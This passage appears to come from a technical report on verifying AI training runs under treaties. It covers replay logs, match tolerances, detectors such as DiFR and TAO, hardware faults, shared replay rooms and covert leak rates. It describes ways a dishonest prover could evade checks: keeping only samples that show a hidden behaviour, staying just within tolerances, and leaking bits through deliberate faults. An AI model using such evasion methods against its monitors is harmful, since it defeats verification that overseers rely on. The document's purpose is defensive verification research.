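Developers don't need to copy every checkpoint to shared storage. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 100,000 chips should save a checkpoint every 1.5 minutes to limit the work lost in crashes. For a trillion-weight model, that comes to more than 14 petabytes a day. Lockwood found signs that developers save many checkpoints on the servers' own drives and copy only some of them to shared storage. A treaty could require a subset of those copies.

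A prover with deterministic software could cut storage to 1.4 petabytes by keeping the hashes of all 1,000 checkpoints but the files of only 100. If the verifier chose a segment whose starting file was missing, the prover would rerun the training from the nearest earlier file and hand over the result, which would have to match the committed hash. The verifier's replays would stay short, but the prover would have to repeat about 9% of the run on average if the verifier chose 20 segments. If a chip had made an unnoticed error in the original run, even an honest prover could never reproduce the committed state.

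Lower precision is another way to shrink checkpoints. *FlashOptim* stores the optimizer's averages in 8 bits, which helps to cut checkpoints by more than half without a measurable loss of quality in its tests. But the prover would have to train this way from the start, because if it compressed ordinary checkpoints afterwards, each replay would begin from slightly different numbers than the original run used.

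### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining data exist before the run starts, so the log can refer to them by identifier. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data, and the prover has to save these data as the run produces them. A verifier can recompute some of the entries but not others:

| Entry | Can the verifier recompute it? |
|---|---|
| Generated text | Yes, with the same weights, seed, batch size and sampling settings |
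| Results from tools, such as a web search | Only if the tool always gives the same result |
| Scores from a test program or a reward model | Yes, with a saved copy of that program or model |
| Scores from people | No |

The log must also include the probability that the generating program assigned to each token, because many training methods use it to calculate the update. With the text, scores and probabilities, the verifier can replay the weight updates without generating anything. This shows that the updates follow from the recorded samples, but not that the model wrote those samples, so the verifier also has to regenerate some of them.

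To replay a training segment, the verifier must know which version of the weights produced each answer. In asynchronous training, the answers used in one step may come from weights several steps old. Suppose a segment starts at step 500 and its first update uses answers from the weights at step 498. The starting checkpoint does not contain those weights, so the verifier must replay the end of the previous segment to recover them. The checkpoint must also include any answers that were finished or half-finished but not yet used. If the developer's software updates the weights while the model is writing an answer, the log must record which version produced each part.

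Tool results must be recorded in full, since a web page may change before the replay. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents that use tools, describes a system that stores a hash of each source text, the version of the document and the exact position of every quotation. A separate program then reloads the log and recomputes the hashes. This detects later changes to the record, but a prover could still have invented the tool's answer before it was recorded. For tools outside the data centre, network taps could provide an independent record.

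Replaying the recorded samples may also fail to reveal how the prover selected them. *SKT* (2026), a system that generates examples for teaching models to use skills, discards failed attempts and keeps the first one that passes two checks. This is an ordinary way to make training data, but a prover could use the same procedure to keep only answers that show some hidden behaviour, and the updates would still replay correctly. The log should therefore include a hash of every attempt and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. *SKT* already records an outcome for each attempt, so this would not be a large change.

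*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a chained log of every weight update and every action in the environment, meaning the simulated task or tools that the model acts on. Even a full replay of the environment from its recorded seed confirms only that the environment would respond the same way again. According to the paper, it does not certify the original training process or the state of the optimizer.

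The prover cannot commit in advance to data that the model has yet to generate, but Baker and colleagues suggest a partial substitute in which the verifier supplies a value that affects the outputs. For example, the verifier could publish a new random seed every hour for the model to use when choosing tokens. Text that matches a seed must have been generated after the seed was published.

This text takes up little space. If a run generated a trillion tokens, storing each token in 4 bytes and its probability in another 4 would take 8 terabytes, less than one checkpoint of a trillion-weight model. Images or large files from tools would add to that.

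### What a common format would have to settle

No standards body is known to have started work on a common format for replayable training logs. Shavit hoped in 2023 that companies would build momentum towards a common format by publishing hashes of their training records. So far each project has designed its own log. Gensyn, for example, used a compact record of the data stream for Open-1B.

The closest existing format is the AI bill of materials, a document that lists a model's data, code and training procedure and is cryptographically bound to the model's weights. According to Aguirre and Millet, the US Army asked for information on such documents in November 2023. Their prototype generates one automatically, but it works only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud, and no third party has audited it. A bill of materials does not record the intermediate states of training, but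 it could serve as the first part of a replay log, followed by the checkpoints and step records.

Other formats record the decisions of finished systems. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveys several, including one for medical AI that extends a standard for health records. Each entry contains hashes of the model and the previous entry. A training log could use the same structure, but it would need different fields. MLCommons might be a suitable host for developing the log format, because it already brings companies together to benchmark how fast storage systems save checkpoints. However, that benchmark does not prescribe a format for real checkpoints.

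The schema, meaning the list of fields and their exact definitions, is harder to agree on than it looks. *Auditability Is Not One Property* at first included a counter and a label in the hash of each update, although neither affected the training, so two runs with identical updates had different hashes. A common format would have to separate the fields that determine the computation from those that are only notes. It would also need a standard order for hashing the weights, since two clusters may divide the same weights into different files.

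ReplayAudit combines a hash chain, which fixes the order of the records, with a Merkle tree. The tree hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. With a million records, the prover can show that one of them belongs to the tree by revealing about 20 hashes, without disclosing the other records.

The parties would then have to decide how long to keep the files. Baker and colleagues suggest that a short period, perhaps days, would reduce the risk of leaks, especially when checks find no discrepancies. But they note that saving programs for later analysis could deter cheating, because a prover would not know how good future tests might be. A compromise would be to let the prover delete most checkpoints once the verifier has finished its replays, but require it to keep the hashes, code and data longer. The verifier could no longer replay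 the deleted segments, but it could still run new tests on the code and data.

The prover can keep the training files or move them to a neutral site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the data centre's operator gives the whole training record to another data centre that both sides trust. Sending 14 petabytes of checkpoints over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about 13 days, while a single checkpoint would take about 19 minutes. It is therefore more practical for the prover to keep the files and release only those the verifier chooses.

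The prover might lose a file, by accident or on purpose. ReplayAudit rejects the run if a file is missing and reports an inconclusive result if the verifier's own software fails. Some drives will break when there are thousands of them. A treaty that adopts the missing-file rule should therefore require a second copy of each file at another site, which would double the storage.

Redaction is the most awkward item, because privacy law can require a developer to delete data that a replay needs. Abdullah X offers a partial solution. The log keeps the deleted example's identifier, and the replay replaces the example with a blank that has no effect on the weights. This produces exactly the model that training without the example would have produced, so it does not match the recorded checkpoint. To check the original segment, the verifier needs the original text. A format could let the prover delay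 deletion until the verifier has drawn its sample, or keep a sealed copy for verification only, if the law permits either. For sensitive collections such as medical records, Baker and colleagues suggest that the organisations that own the data could store it and supply it on request. The replay would then also depend on those organisations keeping every file unchanged.

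## How close a replay must come to count as a match

With complete records, the verifier can rerun a segment and obtain two versions of the same training state, the prover's and its own. An agreement must define when the two match. Under an exact standard, a single differing bit is a mismatch. Under a tolerance standard, the versions match if

$$d(W', W) \le \delta$$

where $W$ is the recorded state, $W'$ is the replayed one, $d$ measures the distance between them and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

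For an exact comparison, the verifier hashes its own result and compares the hash with the prover's commitment. Hashes can't show whether two results match within a tolerance, because files that differ by one bit have unrelated hashes. For that, the comparing computer needs both states in full, or at least corresponding summaries of them. For a trillion-weight model, the full states are two files of about 14 terabytes each.

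### Setting a threshold from honest reruns

Jia and colleagues gave Proof-of-Learning a tolerance because they considered it impossible to reproduce a whole run exactly. The prover saves the weights every $k$ steps. For each pass through the data, the verifier replays the segments with the largest weight changes and measures how far its result is from the recorded weights. Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see in those segments.

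They tried four measures, including the ordinary Euclidean distance:

$$d(W', W) = \sqrt{\sum_i (w'_i - w_i)^2}$$

A single distance measure can give the same value for very different mismatches. The Euclidean distance is 1 if a million weights are each off by 0.001, and also if one weight is off by 1 and the rest match exactly. Another measure, the largest difference in any one weight, is 0.001 in the first case and 1 in the second. A treaty could require a segment to pass on several measures.

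To set the threshold, someone reruns honest segments and notes the largest distance. Jia and colleagues also trained pairs of models with the same design and data but different starting weights and data orders. The distance between two such models, $d_{\text{ref}}$, shows how far apart unrelated runs end up. The threshold must lie between the two figures:

$$\max_t d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

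For a small image model, the largest error in replaying one step was about 0.001 of $d_{\text{ref}}$. Repeating all 78,000 steps from the same start, with the same data order, gave an error of about 0.95 of $d_{\text{ref}}$, so the honest rerun ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would have. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the full-run error to about 0.57 of $d_{\text{ref}}$, but they slowed training and gave no such reduction for a larger image model.

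Errors grow with segment length because every step adds new rounding differences and also works on weights that already differ. If $e_t$ is the difference between the two sets of weights at step $t$, then roughly

$$e_{t+1} \approx A_t e_t + z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the new rounding noise and $A_t$ describes how much the training step stretches or shrinks the existing difference. If each step stretched it by 1%, an early difference would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. A tolerance therefore suits only one segment length. It also depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the learning rate, so Jia and colleagues say the verifier should calibrate it before checking starts. They add that a law could prescribe acceptable values.

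The upper limit in their rule, the distance between two unrelated models, is too generous for a treaty because a violation may move the weights only slightly within one segment. A treaty's threshold should be below the smallest change the parties want to catch. If honest noise is already larger than that change, no threshold will work. According to later analyses cited by Nguyen and colleagues, a cheating prover could pass the Proof-of-Learning check with less computation than honest training requires.

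Nguyen and colleagues use a different yardstick. They divide the replay error by the distance the weights moved during the segment:

$$r = \frac{\|W'_{\text{end}} - W_{\text{end}}\|}{\|W_{\text{end}} - W_{\text{start}}\|}$$

If a segment moves the weights by 10 units and the replay ends 0.02 units away from the recorded weights, $r$ is 0.2%. The verifier sets its tolerance by training a reference model under the same specification and replaying segments of that run. This tolerance, together with statistical checks on the gradients, rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model.

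The models had at most 500,000 weights, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times the computation of one training run, mainly because of the reference model. That is too much computation for a frontier run. The two sides might instead calibrate on a few hundred segments of a public model's training run, carried out on the same chips and software in front of inspectors. They would still have to show that the public model's rounding noise resembles the secret model's.

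### Statistical matching for inference

Researchers have studied approximate matching most thoroughly for inference, where a verifier can gather evidence from thousands of outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the tokens a provider sent with those a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. A verification pilot has since adopted the method.

A language model gives every possible next token a score $\ell_i$. To choose at random, common software adds a random number $g_i$ to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

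$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much the random part counts. If provider and verifier share the seed, they get the same $g_i$, and only numerical differences in the scores can lead them to different tokens. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched. When they don't, DiFR records how far the provider's token fell short of the verifier's favourite:

$$\text{gap} = z_{\text{verifier's token}} - z_{\text{provider's token}}$$

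A gap of 0.01 suggests that rounding changed the outcome of a near-tie, but a gap of 3 is much harder to explain. A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier caps extreme gaps, averages over many tokens, and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues scored their detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 300 tokens, DiFR almost perfectly distinguished a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits from the declared 16-bit version. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version of the method, which compares short numerical summaries of the model's internal values, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights.

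Different hardware made small changes harder to detect. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, the main version of DiFR could reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 after a few thousand tokens when both sides used the same chips and software. It could no longer do so reliably when the verifier pooled honest results from A100 and H200 chips.

The experiments also show that someone has to decide which differences to accept as honest. One widely used program for running models produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit memory compression. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest set because including it would have required accepting changes of that size from everyone. Under a treaty, the prover would want to add noisy but legitimate setups to the honest set, and the verifier would want to keep them out. The parties should therefore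 agree on the set before they see any disputed results.

Several things would have to change for training:

- **The quantity compared.** Training produces weights, not a stream of chosen tokens. The internal-value version of DiFR might adapt better, with both sides multiplying the weights or gradients by the same random matrix to get a short summary. Such summaries roughly preserve distances, so the verifier could compare them without holding both full states.
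- **Independence.** Every inference request starts from the same correct weights. In training, an error in one step affects all later ones, so 1,000 steps do not provide 1,000 separate pieces of evidence.
- **Calibration.** The model, its gradients and usually its learning rate change during a run. A threshold from the first week may be wrong by the last.
- **The violation.** Averaging works for inference because a compressed model affects nearly every answer. A prover may falsify only one training segment, so the verifier needs a reliable verdict on each segment it replays.

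In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply a tolerance to training with some of these problems in mind. Their system checks whether a company added the random noise it promised in order to protect people's data. Untrusted GPUs calculate the gradients, and a protected area of an ordinary processor recalculates a random sample of them. The system accepts small differences between the two results, rejects very large ones and treats those in between as ambiguous. When a 32-bit comparison shows a large difference, the system repeats the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding is much smaller.

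Ge and colleagues warn that a dishonest GPU can exploit any tolerance, so the system also adds up the differences it tolerates and limits the total. A prover who stays just within the tolerance every time soon reaches that limit. The checks slowed language model training by 4.4–14.9%. A treaty could likewise set one limit for each segment and a lower limit for the average across all replayed segments.

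### Tolerances for single operations

A verifier can avoid accumulated error by comparing one operation at a time, starting from inputs that both sides accept. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives each operation in a model its own tolerance and calculates that tolerance in two ways.

One is a bound from the rules of computer arithmetic. For a sum of $n$ numbers in the 32-bit format, the rounding error is at most

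$$\gamma_{n-1} \sum_i |x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku}, \qquad u = 2^{-24}$$

For 4,096 numbers, this allows an error of about 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. Rounding errors partly cancel in practice, so the system normally uses a statistical bound of about $4u\sqrt{k}$, which should hold at least 99.93% of the time. This reduces the allowed error to about 0.0015%.

The other tolerance comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of NVIDIA GPU and recorded how far each operation's results differed between every pair of GPUs. They set the thresholds at three times the largest differences, to leave a safety margin. For language models, these thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated bounds.

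The full procedure raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. The tests also included attempts to change a model's answers with small alterations that stayed within the tolerances. No attempt succeeded against the measured thresholds, even when those thresholds were made three times looser. Against the statistical bounds, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded on a language model with 8 billion weights.

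If two parties get different answers, they repeatedly divide the computation until they have narrowed the dispute to one operation. This follows Srivastava and colleagues' procedure, except that the parties check outputs against thresholds instead of comparing hashes. With the operations split into two groups each round, the search took 11 to 13 rounds and computation equal to 0.4 to 1.2 runs of the model. A party whose result falls outside the calculated bound loses immediately. If the result is within the bound, a committee repeats the operation and votes using the measured threshold. The committee must have an honest majority, which two rival states might struggle to arrange.

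All of these tests used 32-bit inference. A training step would need new thresholds for the backward pass, the optimizer, and the low-precision formats that developers use. Checking every operation would also create many chances for a false rejection. The tested models had 1,000 to 5,000 operations. If a training step has 15,000 and a segment has 100 steps, checking the segment requires 1.5 million comparisons. Keeping false rejections to at most one honest segment in 1,000 would mean that each comparison could wrongly fail only about once in 1.5 billion times. It is better to compare the end states first and examine individual operations only after a mismatch, as Yao and colleagues do with the model's answers.

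Chip designers use a similar combination of exact and approximate checks. The tests for a proposed training chip in *DTX* (2026) demand identical bits wherever the order of addition is fixed. Where the chip may reorder a sum, they allow a relative error that grows with the number of terms $K$:

$$\rho_K = \rho_0\left(1 + \frac{\log_2 K}{8}\right)$$

With 4,096 terms, the allowance is 2.5 times the base value $\rho_0$. In the tests, all 78,292 results checked against a tolerance passed. The tests are meant to find design mistakes, not fraud, but deriving each tolerance from the operation leaves the parties less to negotiate than a single threshold for the whole model.

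### How often honest provers would fail

Even a small error rate causes frequent alarms if the verifier replays many segments. If honest segments fail once in 1,000 replays and the verifier replays 1,000 a month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The table gives the same calculation for other rates. The last column shows how many honest replays the parties would need to run without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than stated.

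| False-alarm rate per replay | Expected alarms per 1,000 replays | Chance of at least one | Clean test replays needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 300,000 |

Existing experiments cover only the upper rows of the table. DiFR's 1% setting would cause about ten false alarms per 1,000 checks. Yao and colleagues found no false alarms in 1,000 inputs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.3%. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly, which is consistent with a mismatch rate of up to 0.14% per step. However, those steps came from a few setups rather than many independent ones.

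An alarm is also weaker evidence of cheating when cheating is rare. Suppose one replayed segment in 10,000 is false, the verifier catches every false one, and one honest segment in 1,000 fails to match. Then 10,000 replays would produce about ten false alarms and one true one.

Errors can also add up within a single audit. Jia and colleagues test each layer's starting weights for randomness and reject the run if any layer fails. On average, the test detected training after seven steps for one image model and after a single step for another. But if each layer has a 1% chance of failing by accident, a randomly initialized model with 50 independent layers would fail about 40% of the time. To keep the total error rate low, a verifier would have to require stronger evidence before failing any layer.

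### Hardware faults

Some honest mismatches come from broken or disturbed hardware, such as when a stray particle flips a bit in memory. AI chips usually have error-correcting memory, which repairs a single flipped bit and typically stops the job when it finds damage it cannot repair, so the log shows a crash. Silent errors in the arithmetic circuits, however, do not appear in the log.

Meta's 2024 report attributes 72 of the 419 failures in 54 days of Llama 3 training to the chips' main memory and six to silent data corruption, an average of one silent error every nine days. In its report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected such errors to affect training every week or two.

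At one error every nine days, a 90-day run with 1,000 segments would have about ten affected segments. An honest prover would then be as likely to produce a mismatch as a cheat with ten false segments, with an 18% chance in 20 replays and a 65% chance in 100. Allowing a tolerance would prevent only the mismatches caused by small errors. The risk could be lower, because a developer who notices an error can return to an earlier checkpoint and record the restart. It could also be higher, because published counts leave out errors that nobody noticed, and many clusters are now larger.

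Repeating a replay shows whether the verifier's own machine caused a mismatch. If the verifier's machines err independently once in 1,000 replays, two will both err on the same segment only about once in a million. But repetition cannot clear a prover whose chip made an error during the original run, because every correct replay will disagree with the record, just as it would after fraud.

### From a mismatch to a finding

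A treaty therefore has to say what happens after the number exceeds the threshold. It could divide the investigation into stages, with the prover disclosing more only if the mismatch remains unexplained:

| Stage | What the parties do | New disclosure by the prover | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The verifier replays the segment on other machines | None | Verifier's fault |
| Explain | The prover checks its log and reruns the segment | Corrected log entries | Record-keeping error |
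| Narrow | Both sides compare hashes to find the first differing step, then the operation | Hashes, then one operation's inputs and outputs | Location of the error |
| Decide | An agreed reference computer repeats the operation, and engineers test the original chip | Access to the chip | Hardware fault or violation |

The verifier should first have to show that the mismatch recurs on machines that pass a known test. The burden of proof should then move to the prover, which has the logs, the staff and the original chips. Each stage needs a deadline so that the prover can't delay until the chip has been scrapped. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a procedural violation in itself. The second option lets the parties respond to obstruction without proving what the prover was hiding.

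Staged disclosure also protects the prover. A verifier might report false mismatches to see more of the prover's data. The agreement could limit how many investigations the verifier may open and let the prover observe the repeated replays.

The third stage works best if the prover stored a hash for every step. Suppose a chip made one transient error at step 540, and the log has hashes only at steps 500 and 600. The prover's rerun of the segment will match the verifier's, and neither party can tell where in the segment the original run went wrong. A hash for every step would show that the record first differs from the replay at step 540. They still may not be able to find the faulty operation, because the original run did not keep the intermediate results within that step. Engineers may be able to reproduce the error if the chip has a permanent defect, but the chip will test as healthy if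 the error was a single transient event.

Some cases will therefore end without a proven cause, so the treaty needs a rule for them. It could allow a limited number of unexplained faults, based on the fault rate in test runs. If honest faults affect 1% of segments, the chance of five or more in 100 replays is about 0.3%, so five would justify a finding against the prover. Allowing four would cover nearly all honest runs, but it could also let a few deliberate violations pass. The verifier could reduce that risk by replaying extra segments after each unexplained fault, examining the affected data and counting repeated faults across all of the prover's runs.

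### Exactness or tolerance

The strongest reason to require an exact match is that the prover can then no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. Cankaya argues that once the prover records its batch size, hardware and software setup, a check of inference either passes or fails. Rounding then becomes evidence of whether the prover used the setup it declared. Statistical methods can limit how much information or computation a prover hides in the noise, but they cannot reduce it to zero. With an exact standard, the parties also don't need to do calibration runs or negotiate a threshold.

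Honest setup errors are fairly easy to recognise under an exact standard. If the verifier installs the wrong driver, most segments will probably fail, including those from a public test run, whereas a temporary chip fault usually affects one segment. But an exact standard requires the prover to use deterministic software from the start, however much that slows training, and the verifier to have the same type of chip or a perfect imitation of it.

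A tolerance lets the prover keep its usual software and lets the verifier use different chips from the prover's. Yao and colleagues ran the chip maker's standard kernels with only 0.3% added delay. A tolerance may also be the only option for a run that began before the agreement. But the parties must calibrate the threshold for each type of model and hardware, and accept that some small violations will look like noise.

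An agreement could limit the tolerance to the steps that need it. The data order, random numbers, hyperparameters and file hashes involve no uncertain rounding, so they should match exactly on any hardware. The verifier could apply a tolerance to the replayed weights only where different chips or nondeterministic software rule out an exact match, and could settle disputed operations by running them on an emulator of the prover's chip.

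## Where the replay happens and who trusts it

A comparison, whether exact or approximate, is only as credible as the machine that performs it. The verifier needs to know that the machine ran the segment and reported the result correctly. The prover has to load its weights, data and training code onto the same machine, and needs to know that none of them will reach the verifier. A verifier that builds the machine could hide a transmitter inside, and a prover that builds it could program it to report a match every time.

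### Three ways to divide control

One option is for the verifier to control the machine while the prover controls the room around it. Baker and colleagues describe small "trusted clusters" of computers that the verifier supplies, guards and operates. The prover monitors the cables, blocks radio signals (perhaps with a large metal cage) and makes sure operators leave without storage devices. Someone could still bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues point out that the prover already runs that risk in its own data centres.

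If the replay runs on the verifier's own machine, the verifier can be confident about which program ran. But the prover's secrets are then on a rival's hardware, and only the room housing the machine keeps them from leaking.

The two sides can also swap roles. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* includes an option in which the prover recomputes the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. The verifier then needs to see little more than whether the hashes match, but it must make sure the machine isn't repeating a stored answer. Random draws help because if the run's checkpoints take up 14 petabytes, a machine with 140 terabytes of storage could hold the answers to at most 1% of the possible draws. The enclosure also has to block all contact with the outside. Even then, the verifier can't tell what kind of program turned the inputs into the outputs.

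A jointly built facility has a precedent in nuclear arms control. CIVET, a system for analysing radiation readings from warheads, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. It gave inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. Replaying AI training takes far more complex chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that such a chip does only what it is supposed to do. Each side can instead bring its own machines to a shared room and require their results to match.

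| Arrangement | What the verifier learns | What the verifier must trust | What the prover must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's machine in a room the prover controls | The result, plus anything that leaks | That nobody has tampered with its machine | That the room does not leak |
| Prover's machine in an enclosure the verifier controls | Whether hashes match, and how much data and time the job took | That the machine had no stored answers or outside help | That the enclosure contains no hidden sensors |
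| Both sides' machines in a shared room | The answer on which the machines agree | Its own machine and the shared wiring | Its own machine, the shared wiring and the room |

### Cankaya's reference design

Cankaya has worked out the shared room in the most detail. The design has to fit existing data centres, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. It is a working draft that invites experts to find its mistakes. It runs as follows:

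1. A network tap copies the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside, and hashes it. The tap has fixed circuits and no software, and it does not interpret the contents.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive the same ones. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the plaintext, meaning the original traffic, together with a list of what each stretch of it contains.
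4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into an isolated room in the prover's data centre.
5. The prover supplies the matching plaintext and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
6. At least three small clusters check the hashes, rerun the work and apply the treaty's rules. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third.
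7. If the clusters agree, an answer leaves the room and both sides see it. When there is no problem, it could contain nothing but the hashes the verifier chose.

Missing or altered plaintext counts as a failure by the prover, and a mismatch leads to an investigation. A disagreement between the clusters also leads to an investigation, and no answer leaves the room.

Both sides need to inspect only the simple parts that control where data can go. A fibre splitter, for example, is made of fused glass strands, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The verifier's equipment might still hide information in the exact timing or wavelength of its light. The prover therefore converts every outgoing message into an electrical signal and back into light, which removes these variations. Another splitter sends a copy back to the verifier's equipment, so the verifier can check that the prover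 forwarded the message unchanged.

The clusters need fast AI chips, and a verifier may not have any that it trusts. Cankaya proposes dividing each party's cluster into an "executor" that does the heavy computing and a small, trusted "instructor" that manages it. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but withholds the result the prover claimed, so the executor can't fake a match by copying it.

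Withholding the result from the executor is harder in training than in inference. The recorded end of one segment is also the start of the next, so an executor that has already replayed segment 41 has seen the claimed result of segment 40. The instructor would have to wipe the executor's memory between jobs. The prover also supplies the inputs, and if its engineers had sabotaged the executor's chip, it might hide a hint about the expected result in those inputs for the chip to read.

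Cankaya illustrates the design with a single inference request, and several parts of the design would be harder to apply to training. For inference, a tap can sit at the edge of a group of a few hundred chips. A training run might need one perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster links inside it.

The replay room would also have to grow. Cankaya suggests it could be as small as three server racks. If a 90-day run on 100,000 chips were split into 1,000 segments, each segment would take 9,000 chip-days, and a rack of 72 similar chips would need 125 days to replay one. With 10,000 segments, it would still need 12.5 days. Each of the three clusters has to do this work, so a room for replaying training would need many more racks or much shorter segments.

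Speed also conflicts with independence. The cross-check is only useful if the three clusters don't share weaknesses, so Cankaya wants them to come from different suppliers. But their results must match exactly, and emulating the prover's chips on ordinary processors is too slow for whole training segments. If all three clusters used the prover's chip model as the executor, one hidden flaw in that chip could affect all of them. The instructors would then have to catch the error by recomputing a sample of individual operations.

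Cankaya leaves some practical questions open, including how to install and power the equipment securely and how many rooms to build. A room in every data centre would keep the prover's data on site but create more places that could leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its secrets to them.

### Whether to build chips that both sides trust

A chip that both sides trusted would make most of these arrangements unnecessary. Cankaya recommends that researchers give such chips very low priority, because nobody can show that a complex chip has no hidden functions. Researchers have demonstrated sabotage that changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the circuit layout unchanged and is almost invisible even under an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both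 rivals could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Supporters of trustworthy hardware can point to trusted execution environments (TEEs), which many chips already have. A TEE is a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter, and it can sign a statement of which program it ran. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that there may be no need to choose between verifiability and privacy, since TEEs are meant to provide both. Cankaya also works at MIRI, so this is partly a disagreement among colleagues.

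*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses a TEE for the replay itself. The system is for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to see. The company trains on ordinary chips, records the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers, and gives the customer hashes of those values. The customer then picks a sample of layers and steps, and the TEE, which runs on slow, protected hardware, recomputes only that sample.

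This works if the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, the manufacturer builds a unique secret number into each chip and publishes certificates for the keys derived from it. If those secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, the chip's signatures prove nothing. A Chinese verifier would have to believe that an American manufacturer had never given such a key to its government, and an American verifier would have to believe the same of Huawei.

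Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student broke Intel's security module with a laptop in 2020, and that 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protective features came to light in 2024. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a workshop on AI verification, adds that current versions of these features offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also generally impractical for running or training the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

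*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes solving the trust problem with a separate "guarantee processor", ideally with an open-source design. It sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip. Both sides could study an open design, but they would still have to confirm that the factory followed it.

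Such hardware would take years to arrive. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) estimates that the mechanisms treaties most need would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Ansari also argues that critics set the standard too high, since nuclear inspectors only need equipment that reveals tampering, not equipment that prevents it. Revealing tampering helps against a prover who opens a sealed box, but not against a manufacturer who sabotaged the chip before it was sealed.

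For rival states, Cankaya has the better case at present, because the shared room doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. Both approaches use small devices to monitor a large, untrusted one: the tap, the instructor and the guarantee processor. If engineers ever build electronics that both rivals trust, these devices are the most likely place to start.

### How small a leak matters

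Cankaya considers it much more achievable to push hidden communication below kilobits per second than to eliminate it. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each would take about 250 years to leave the building:

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{1{,}000 \text{ bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^9 \text{ seconds}$$

Many secrets are far smaller than a model's weights:

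| Secret | Time at 1 kilobit per second | Time at 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 0.3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 500-byte message from a customer | 4 seconds | 67 minutes |
| 10-kilobyte description of a training method | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| Trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter | 250 years | 250,000 years |

A limit that protects the weights can therefore leave the training method exposed. A rival with enough chips might well prefer the method, because it could then train its own models.

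The kilobit target is for the prover's own servers, where the prover might smuggle out the results of undeclared work. Cankaya sets a much stricter standard for the replay room, where the verifier's devices handle the prover's secrets and a leak of even a few bits could matter. Strict protection is more practical because the room is small, which is another reason to worry about how much it would have to grow to replay training.

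Official answers can leak information too. If the verifier could run any test with a yes-or-no answer, it could ask whether the learning rate was above a certain value, then repeat the question with other values until it knew the number. Ten questions are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. The prover therefore has to approve each test as well as the length of its answer. In Cankaya's design, the trusted devices can check that both sides have signed a program before it runs. Shavit wanted tests to be kept secret, which is harder when the prover has to approve them.

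A malicious machine could also send signals by failing on purpose. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit and wants the parties to agree on a maximum rate. But a machine can leak more than one bit per fault by choosing which checks to spoil. If the room runs 1,000 checks a month and a machine spoils ten of them, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose the ten, enough to encode about 78 bits. At that rate, a 10-kilobyte description would take about 85 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only four months. This supports Cankaya's rule that confidential data must not leave the site even in encrypted form, because a verifier who already had the encrypted files would only need to steal the key.

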